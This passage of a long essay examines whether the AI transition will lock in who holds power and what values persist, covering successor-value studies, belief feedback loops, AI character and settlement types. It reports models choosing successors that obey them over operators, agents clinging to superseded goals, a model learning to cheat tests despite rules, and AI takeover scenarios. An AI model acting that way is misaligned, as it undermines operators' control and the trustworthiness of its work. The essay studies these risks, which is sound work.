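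AI systems might also try to pass on their values to their successors. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to when a model uses it. Different versions learned that they were their stored numbers (weights), the process running at that moment, their whole family of models, their goal or their preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements. Each version then had to imagine that it was about to retire after building a more capable successor, and choose how the successor would relate to it.

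| What the model learned that it is | Successor continues the model | Successor obeys the model over the operator | Successor follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| The running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its family of models | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

A successor can share a model's family, goal or preferences, but it has different weights and runs as a different process. The models mostly described the successor as a continuation of themselves only when they identified with something it could share. In another scenario, even models without the extra training chose to pass on their own preferences in 98% of answers. These were multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do with real power over its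 successor. If models did behave this way, their values might last longer, but people would have less control over what those values were.

### Beliefs that nobody chose

Models also learn from what their users write, and users learn from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief.

In one mathematical model, many people estimate the same quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and also consults a shared AI that has learned from everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own beliefs. They therefore count some of their evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

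Suppose there are *n* people. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. When a piece of evidence has gone from the people to the AI and back, its total weight has changed by a factor of

*n*λ₁λ₂

If this factor is below 1, early errors fade and everyone approaches the truth. Above 1, the errors gain weight exponentially, and new measurements can't outweigh them. With 100 people, the factor exceeds 1 if each side gives the other slightly more than a tenth of the weight it gives itself. At a factor of 1.1, fifty round trips multiply the weight of an early error by about 117. The factor wouldn't automatically be enormous for a chatbot with a billion users, because people tend to trust a crowd less as it grows. Fact-checking also weakens the loop.

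Qiu and colleagues then had a language model play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that knew all their opinions. On each of four controversial topics, the group's opinions clustered near one extreme. The simulated people received no new facts that might have changed their minds, so they were more likely to agree on an extreme view than real people would be.

The evidence from real users is mixed. The researchers measured the variety of ideas in about 838,000 chatbot conversations from a year of use. Among ideas about morality, politics or religion, variety fell over time for people using GPT-4 but rose for people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates for which there was enough data. In a stricter analysis of the most active users, all six measures of variety pointed downwards after updates, but only two were statistically significant.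 The data show what people wrote about, which may differ from what they believed.

If the loop is strong, the AI transition could settle what later people and AI systems believe without giving the winners what they wanted. In the mathematical model, the final belief depends on chance errors made near the start, so nobody could have controlled it.

### Values that last and the right to change them

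Much of the change in AI values so far has been deliberate. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared 40 personality traits across releases and found that the largest difference between any two ChatGPT models averaged 0.26 on its scale, compared with 0.13 for both Google's Gemini and Anthropic's models. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) found that, across four major upgrades, the newer model scored lower on 26 of 30 comparisons of undesirable traits. Models can also change without a new name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

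There is also some continuity in values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models from one company shared more values with each other than with models from other companies.

Companies also revise the values they publish. OpenAI published its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, in May 2024 and has revised it repeatedly since. The February 2025 revision put more emphasis on intellectual freedom. The Model Spec also sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules take priority over instructions from developers and users. OpenAI keeps the right to revise the document, so a particular rule may last only until the next version.

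The dominance claim depends partly on whether AI systems' values last or only the right to revise them does. If the values last, people at the conference on the stars will have to work with AI systems whose values somebody chose decades earlier. If only the right to revise them lasts, the transition has settled whose instructions the systems follow, but the people at the conference can still change their minds. Forethought's essay on path-dependence allows for a middle case, in which the lasting values include rules for how they should change.

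If a model's values are easy to change, a thief who stole it, or a faction that captured the company's board, could retrain it as readily as the original developers could. Making values harder to change would protect against this, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct. In a small example of that difficulty, Menon and colleagues changed their agents' instructions halfway through a task, and two of the models consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

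### AI character as a lever

In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill called the character of AI systems one of the most important and neglected influences on how the transition goes. As AI does more of the world's work, choosing its character becomes like choosing the personality of almost the entire workforce, including the advisers of heads of state and the systems that run armies. MacAskill expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, including many they don't have strong views on, where the AI's dispositions will determine the outcome. A handful of companies currently choose those dispositions, and their choices may set a precedent for superintelligence.

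MacAskill would like AI to be somewhere between an obedient tool and an independent agent with its own aims. It could encourage people to think about their values and about the effects of their actions on others, without promoting a particular moral view. An AI's character could also affect who holds power later. If several democracies wrote an AI constitution together, each would have a reason to forbid the AI from helping any member's leader stage a coup.

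Commercial or military pressure could override the character a company chose for its AI. Wiblin suggested that people might not want to use an AI if they disliked the values behind its advice. An army might insist on weapons that fire when ordered. Ordinary training can also override that character, because a company that rewards a coding model for passing tests may teach it to cheat, regardless of the model's constitution.

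This objection is strong for traits that lose sales or battles, but weaker for the many small choices that customers hardly notice, which are a large part of what MacAskill has in mind. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel with their brother may not mind whether the AI mentions the brother's side, but the habit could matter a great deal across billions of conversations. Where competition does determine AI character, the people who wrote the first constitutions will have little influence on the later future, and the AI systems acting then will have whatever values best helped such systems to sell or fight.

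### When AI systems are the later actors

If AI systems took control, they would make the decisions that shape the later future, and developers could no longer enforce their right to rewrite them. Christiano has long warned of such a takeover. One worry is that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, so they learn to exploit flaws in the grading.

Khursheed and colleagues produced a small version of this problem. They trained gpt-oss-20b on coding exercises that it could pass by cheating, then gave it new tasks that nobody could pass honestly. Its cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and models with a constitution that forbade cheating still learned to cheat. Cheating on a coding test is far less serious than taking over the world, but the result shows that a reward can teach a model to do something its developers explicitly told it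 not to do.

MacAskill suggests training AI systems to be averse to risk, so that a system with bad aims would rather make a deal than attempt a takeover. Suppose a system has an even chance of seizing a world economy worth $1 quadrillion, and would be left with $1 if it failed. If it values every dollar equally, it will refuse any offer below $500 trillion. If it values each tenfold increase equally, as the great powers did in Moorhouse's example, it should accept anything above about $32 million. For this to work, the AI would have to believe that people would pay, and its aversion to risk, like any other value, would have to survive later training.

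An AI takeover could be terrible for the people alive at the time. Whether it would be bad for the very distant future depends on how the AI's civilisation would compare with a human one. Human extinction, by contrast, might leave no civilisation at all. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill's guesses about other species and aliens imply roughly a 25% chance that nobody would replace us. Someone who thought any replacement just as good as humanity would therefore still have a reason to prevent extinction, but it would be a quarter as strong as if no replacement were possible.

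The same person would have no such reason to prevent an AI takeover, because the AI would probably be a replacement too. To call the takeover bad in the long run, they would have to judge the AI's civilisation worse than a human one and expect the difference to last. If both civilisations' values drifted for millions of years, which one started in control might eventually make little difference. So anyone who thinks an AI takeover this century would make the distant future worse accepts that some effects of who wins can last that long.

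## When newcomers and new arguments can still change a settlement

Some effects of the AI transition could last for millions of years while others fade, so it matters which kinds of settlement later people could change. Somebody living forty years after AGI, around the time of the conference on the stars, could check four things:

- *Entry*: newcomers (people, groups or minds with no power at the time of the settlement) can gain power without the incumbents' consent.
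- *Persuasion*: reasons can change what the incumbents do.
- *Lasting rules*: the rules for changing the settlement survive people who dislike their results.
- *Unclaimed resources*: something valuable still belongs to nobody.

### What to look for

Entry by newcomers is easiest to see in business. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. In *Liberalism Forever*, Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong and Peter Salib of the University of Houston use this example to argue that early owners need not stay dominant. An owner who hoards a resource gives other people a reason to invent substitutes, which they can do without the owner's permission. Evidence of entry would include people who have gained money, office or a following despite opposition from the most powerful.

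Many newcomers started with little to offer except their work. L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) argues that AI able to replace labour would give society less reason to care about people and would entrench existing powers. Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital* describes a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls today's resources also controls what those resources produce. If all owners earned the same return and reinvested it, each would keep the same share of the world's wealth, and someone who started with nothing would always have nothing. The model has fit the world badly so far, but Christiano thinks there is a good chance that AI will change this.

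Owners could still gain on one another, though this wouldn't help a newcomer who owns nothing. A commenter on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* expects people who are more patient to gain influence slowly. A new shortage, such as of energy rather than computing power, could also split the old elite.

People who cannot gain a share of power can sometimes still persuade those who hold it. Frederick the Great, who ruled Prussia in the eighteenth century, wrote philosophy and believed in religious tolerance, a free press and the abolition of torture. His subjects could hope to change his mind, but they had no way to hold him or his successors to what he believed. *The Enlightened Absolutists* contrasts him with the English monarchy after the revolution of 1688–89, which now needed Parliament's assent for major changes to taxes or loan terms. Parliament could credibly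 threaten to remove the monarch and had committed itself to funding the state, so both sides had good reason to keep the bargain. Rules are more likely to last if someone who could have ignored a defeat under them has accepted it.

People can also keep a procedure going after it has stopped doing its job. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a discussion on LessWrong, notes that revolutionaries took the French nobles' capital by force. It then imagines a less violent alternative, in which some nobles make the law so complex and the finances so full of loopholes that the other nobles lose their rights through due process. So we should check that outsiders sometimes win, as well as that people still vote.

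Unclaimed resources can give newcomers a start when the incumbents won't share. A group that could reach an empty star system could build its own economy there and, if star systems are easy to defend, keep it. But incumbents may be able to block access. If the United States used its lead in rocket launches to keep rivals out of space, as Davidson and Parrack discussed in their Forethought conversation, everyone else might be unable to use most of the solar system even though nobody owned it.

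Any of the four conditions can fail while the others hold. If only entry fails, a council of founding states might listen to petitioners, obey its voting rules and leave distant galaxies unclaimed, but admit new members only by unanimous vote. If only persuasion fails, a democracy's citizens might never change their minds, but new voters could outnumber them. If only lasting rules fail, warlords might be open to argument and anyone could found a colony, but nobody would obey a vote they had lost. If only unclaimed resources are missing, every star has an owner, but newcomers can win elections and tax the owners or break up their holdings.

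The dominance claim is about who acts at later hinges and with what values. Entry and persuasion count most against it because they change these directly. Lasting rules and unclaimed resources matter mostly because they help newcomers gain power and let people who have changed their minds act on their new views. Unclaimed galaxies, for example, would do little to keep the future open if one ruler who couldn't be persuaded owned every ship that could reach them.

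### Five settlements compared

| Settlement | Entry | Persuasion | Lasting rules | Unclaimed resources | Dominance claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | No | If the ruler listens | No | Whatever the ruler leaves alone | Holds in part; holds fully once the ruler's views are fixed |
| Hegemon with a fixed constitution enforced by AI | No | Possible, but people can't act on it | The rules last but allow no change | Only if the constitution reserves some | Holds |
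| Hegemon with an amendable constitution | By the routes the constitution allows | Yes | If no faction controls enforcement | Possibly | Fails if outsiders can win amendments; otherwise holds in part |
| Several powers with secure borders | Not across borders; varies within them | Varies | Varies | Until the powers have claimed everything | Holds in part: for who owns what, less for how they use it |
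| Many competitors with no lasting winner | Yes | Weak | No | Briefly | Fails |

The fixed constitution leaves less room for later change than the single ruler, even though most people would much rather live under it. A dictator can change his mind, but an AGI built to enforce a particular text is supposed to keep enforcing it, and if its makers built it well, other people changing their minds will have no effect. The constitution could still let everyone worship, trade and govern their town as they liked, while its division of the galaxies stayed as the founders wrote it. The dominance claim would hold for everything the text covered, but later people or the AGI could decide what the text left out.

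Whether an amendable constitution is much better than a fixed one depends on how many votes an amendment needs and how many the founding bloc controls. If an amendment needs two-thirds of the vote, any bloc with more than a third can stop it. If the founders' heirs hold 40% of the vote and never change their minds, then on the matters they care about, the constitution is as fixed as if it had no amendment clause. The useful evidence is whether an amendment that the founding bloc opposed has ever passed.

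Several secure powers would spread the risk without reducing it on average. Suppose there are five equal powers and each independently has a 20% chance of staying open to new arguments. The chance that at least one does is about 67%, compared with 20% for a single world government. But the expected share of resources held by open powers is still 20%. Someone who wants good ideas to survive somewhere should strongly prefer the five powers, while someone who wants most of the universe to benefit has less reason to.

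With many competitors, the winners of the transition don't stay ahead, so the dominance claim fails. Later people may still not get to choose, because a group that stops to think about what to do with its star system may lose it to a group that doesn't. In that case, nobody decides how things turn out.

### Openness by permission

The hardest case to classify is a settlement that keeps changing, perhaps a great deal, but admits only the newcomers and ideas that its incumbents approve. *The Choice Transition* describes a similar case, in which new forces can still arise after a coalition has learned to steer history, but only once the coalition has understood and accepted them. One example is a new theory of population ethics that spreads because somebody has found a clever answer to an old objection.

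Newcomers may do little to change a policy if its supporters choose them. Suppose that on a council of 100, 60 members favour a policy and 40 oppose it. In each round, a tenth of each side retires, and the majority fills all ten seats with newcomers who share its view. After two rounds, about 32 opponents are left, so the majority has more than two-thirds of the seats and may be able to rewrite the rules of admission. After 20 rounds, newcomers hold about 88 of the seats, and support for the policy has grown from 60 members to about 95.

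Newcomers who need the incumbents' permission to enter gain more lasting influence when the incumbents can't easily take it back. Goldstein and Salib describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a rich elite faces a possible revolt. The elite could promise to share its wealth, but the poor expect it to break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this, because the typical voter then sets taxes and the elite would need a coup or broad consent to undo the change. Once the poor have the vote, they no longer need the elite's permission to keep it, and they can help decide who comes in next.

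*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a similar path for AI systems. People would gradually extend legal rights and relax restrictions as each side earned the other's trust. The rights would include inalienable ownership of an AI's own weights and of the computing power it needs to exist. The paper argues that a superintelligence whose existence was legally and physically secure would find a violent takeover wasteful. If the rights were truly inalienable, AI systems that had them would no longer depend on incumbents' approval. But incumbents would first decide which systems had earned trust, and they might trust mainly the ones that agreed with them.

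In both of these proposals, incumbents share power partly because they fear the newcomers, so newcomers who frighten nobody may never get a share. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that groups facing discrimination made much of their progress by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves, which animals such as chickens can't do. Designers could make digital minds that sincerely enjoyed their servitude and never complained, and these minds might never ask for a say even if they had a strong moral claim to one.

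The dominance claim is partly true under openness by permission. The transition determines who the gatekeepers are, and how much else it determines depends on whether the people they admit can later outvote them.

### Ending persuasion without force

Incumbents who wanted to stop new arguments have usually had to burn books or arrest people. In the future they might not have to, because there might be nobody left whom the arguments could persuade.

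At present people can change their own beliefs and preferences only clumsily, for example by finding new friends, meditating or taking drugs. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill expects that people will become able to choose them precisely. A digital person could edit the numbers that make up their mind, and a biological person might do something similar through the brain's chemistry. A religious zealot could choose complete certainty, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. People who aren't extremists might come under pressure to make themselves permanently unable to accept whatever their neighbours found repugnant. Some of these choices would last because the person would have no motive to undo them, as with someone who wants to obey a certain teacher and also wants to go on wanting this.

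Evidence can change a very confident belief, but not a completely certain one. Suppose someone is 99.9999% sure of a religion and then meets six independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if the religion is false. By the ordinary rules of probability, their confidence should fall to about 50%. If they had started at exactly 100%, no amount of such evidence would lower it.

Irrevocable choices also accumulate. If 1% of the people still open to persuasion fixed their beliefs each decade and nobody ever changed back, about 37% of those open at the start would still be open after 1,000 years, but only about 1 in 23,000 after 10,000 years. New people with open minds could replace them, so in the long run persuasion might depend on newcomers.

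A new moral argument can spread only if a few people are willing to hear it out before it is popular. Parents and AI developers could remove those first listeners by designing every new mind to hold the prevailing view.

A reader in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* drew the opposite conclusion from the same technologies. The reader argued that if people can redesign themselves and their descendants, and evolutionary pressure then selects among beliefs, future people should turn out very different from us. Their bodies, abilities and tastes may well be very different. But people can change almost everything else about themselves while protecting one belief, and if that belief is about who should own the stars, the settlement will stay the same.

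Goldstein and Salib make the better objection that people who close their minds put themselves at a disadvantage. A visionary who retreats to the desert to avoid unwelcome truths may die there without followers, while an evangelist who seeks converts risks being converted. If open debate favours truth over catchiness, people who avoid it should lose influence. This is plausible for groups that compete on fairly equal terms, but it applies much less to a single ruler, who has no competitors to lose influence to. AI may also reduce the disadvantage, because an AI missionary with fixed beliefs could argue with everyone without risking conversion.

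### What advisers let through

Even open-minded incumbents will hear most arguments through AI advisers. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) is hopeful about "choice engines", AI systems that could help people overcome poor information and biased thinking while leaving the choice to them. Advisers like these could find the best case against a policy, explain it in terms the ruler already accepts, and point out obvious factual errors that courtiers would be too frightened to mention.

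But incumbents choose their own advisers. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that politicians today pick advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* cites research in which people using AI-powered search on political topics looked for confirmation more than people using ordinary search, even when the underlying sources were balanced. It also warns that when journalists, politicians and citizens all consult the same systems, the answers may converge on shared defaults. Incumbents might therefore hear only their own side if they use different advisers, or all miss the same argument if they share one.

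Filtering could do harm even when everyone means well. A September 2026 conversation from Forethought discussed how rejecting moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. For most of history, abolishing slavery would have seemed weird to many people. Yet a ruler who accepted every strange conclusion a clever machine could defend would be easy to manipulate. A reasonable safeguard would be to let advisers who serve rival interests answer one another before the ruler decides, since an argument that persuades only when nobody is allowed to reply is probably not a good one.

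Even an honest adviser with a good argument may be unable to get it across. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. A version of a person that had reflected for millions of simulated years might have the same trouble explaining its conclusions to the original person.

### Whether agreement or trade could do the work

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would lead every likely incumbent to the same view, partly because many people don't want moral arguments to change what they do. Someone might help the poor, believing this is the best thing they can do, and carry on even after learning that something else would be better. Moral arguments change the behaviour only of people who want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, and most of us don't always want that. For example, you may suspect that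 after years of earnest reflection you would find no good reason to spend more on your partner's birthday than on a stranger, but you will probably still buy the present.

Abundance might help, since people who already have everything they want for themselves might act on even a weak wish to do good. But billionaires today give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth would bring in at a 5% return. Superintelligence would also offer them many new ways to spend money on themselves.

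Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in *moral trade*, in which people with different values exchange things that matter more to one side than to the other. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob about litter, she can stop littering if he starts recycling. On a larger scale, suppose most people want a comfortable and familiar kind of utopia, and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have every other reachable galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they wanted without anyone changing their mind. MacAskill used to put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1% of what it could be. Because of arguments like those in the essay, he now puts it at 5–10%.

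Trade works best when people want different things. It does little for two groups that both want to use every galaxy for worship but follow different gods. Some goods can serve two views at once, such as a society that is both very happy and very wise. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think such overlap is unlikely when each side wants as much as possible of one very particular thing.

Goldstein and Salib reply that even these groups could gain by specialising. If one were better at building engines and the other at turning matter into computers, both could get more done, and sooner. Speed matters to both because more of the cosmos passes permanently out of reach every year. Goldstein and Salib are right about this, so a fixed division of the stars needn't end cooperation. But specialising doesn't give either group what it could get only by converting the other.

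Trade between people with different moral views also can't replace letting newcomers in, because a newcomer with nothing to sell has nothing to bargain with. Under a single ruler, there may be nobody with different values who owns anything. A majority could also vote to ban an activity that a minority values highly, leaving the minority unable to buy it at any price. Worse, somebody who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care paid them. Trade therefore needs rules that protect minorities and punish extortion, and those rules have to hold even when powerful people dislike them.

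### Rules that protect change

If people can change everything about a settlement, somebody will sooner or later try to capture it. A party that won one fair election could abolish the next, or give its own AI command of the army. To prevent this, the founders have to make some rules impossible to change by ordinary vote. But then people who come later may be unable to change those rules even when they have excellent reasons.

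*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it could be good to design an institution so that only a few endorsed processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, can change it. An AGI enforcing this arrangement would stop a coup but accept the result of a valid vote, even one that would have horrified the founders. The paper acknowledges that this might require some of the same methods as locking in particular values. It also argues that some stability may be necessary anyway, because a society with none could never rule out bad values becoming permanent.

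The exceptions are hard to specify. People sometimes vote to show loyalty to their group, and a procedure that gives everyone what they want can produce very different results from one that pools their best guesses about what is right. Founders who entrench either kind of procedure will influence the outcome for as long as it lasts. The old worry about who judges which arguments are better also applies, because an AGI that yields only to genuine reflection has to decide which reflection is genuine.

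AI makes voting hard to specify too. Goldstein and Salib point out that if every AI had a vote, AI voters could soon swamp human ones, and anyone who could afford enough computing power could create an electorate that agreed with them. They consider several remedies:

- denying the vote to AI systems that simply do what a particular person wants
- capping the total weight of AI votes
- limiting how fast AI systems can reproduce
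- requiring new AI systems to vary randomly in ideology or to have basic liberal values

They think many of these rules would have to be constitutional, so that an ordinary majority couldn't repeal them.

A cap on AI votes could protect elections at first but later keep newcomers out. If AI votes could never count for more than a fifth of the total, someone who controlled every AI voter would still need more than 37.5% of the human vote to win. That protection is real, though far from complete. If AI systems with values of their own one day made up 99% of all minds, however, the same cap would still limit them to a fifth of the vote.

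Goldstein and Salib are nevertheless confident that markets and democracy, suitably adapted, are the best way to govern the far future. They say Karl Marx saw real dangers in industrialisation but failed to predict how liberal societies would respond. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, even if they don't know which policy is best. The losers accept the result because they expect to have another chance. This ability to correct mistakes should become more valuable as the future becomes harder to predict.

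They are less keen on entrusting any of it to a specially designed process of reflection. At 3% growth, an economy becomes about 360 times as large in 200 years, so a society that wanted to think for two centuries before anything changed would have to stop growing. A superintelligence could do the thinking in an hour, but they would only let it propose its conclusions and defend them publicly, with no special power to impose them. They also doubt that people in a liberal society would want permanent deals enforced by AI, because people can already bind themselves for as long as they like through contracts, laws and elections.

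Goldstein and Salib argue that no institution in history has had the uncontested dominance that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes, and that elections, rights and the separation of powers exist partly to prevent it. This is a fair criticism of treating lock-in as a purely technical matter, but it is weaker as a prediction that lock-in won't happen, because these protections have always relied on rulers needing other people. In a podcast about *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib themselves discussed how loyal AI officials and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive.

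The paper gives two replies. New technology might give ordinary citizens weapons that rulers would have to fear, and AI systems might have their own goals and demand a share of the wealth. Either could restore some bargaining power, but arming citizens would be a very dangerous way to keep a democracy accountable, and the AI systems' demands would protect people only if the systems took their side.

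The English bargain of 1689 held because the Crown needed Parliament's money and Parliament could remove the monarch. A ruler with a fully automated economy and army would need nobody's money and have little reason to fear removal. Entrenched rules could still bind such a ruler if other groups kept control of something the ruler needed, such as some of the computing power or the authority to command the robots. Otherwise the rules would depend on the AI systems refusing to break them, and somebody would have had to build the systems that way before the ruler took power.
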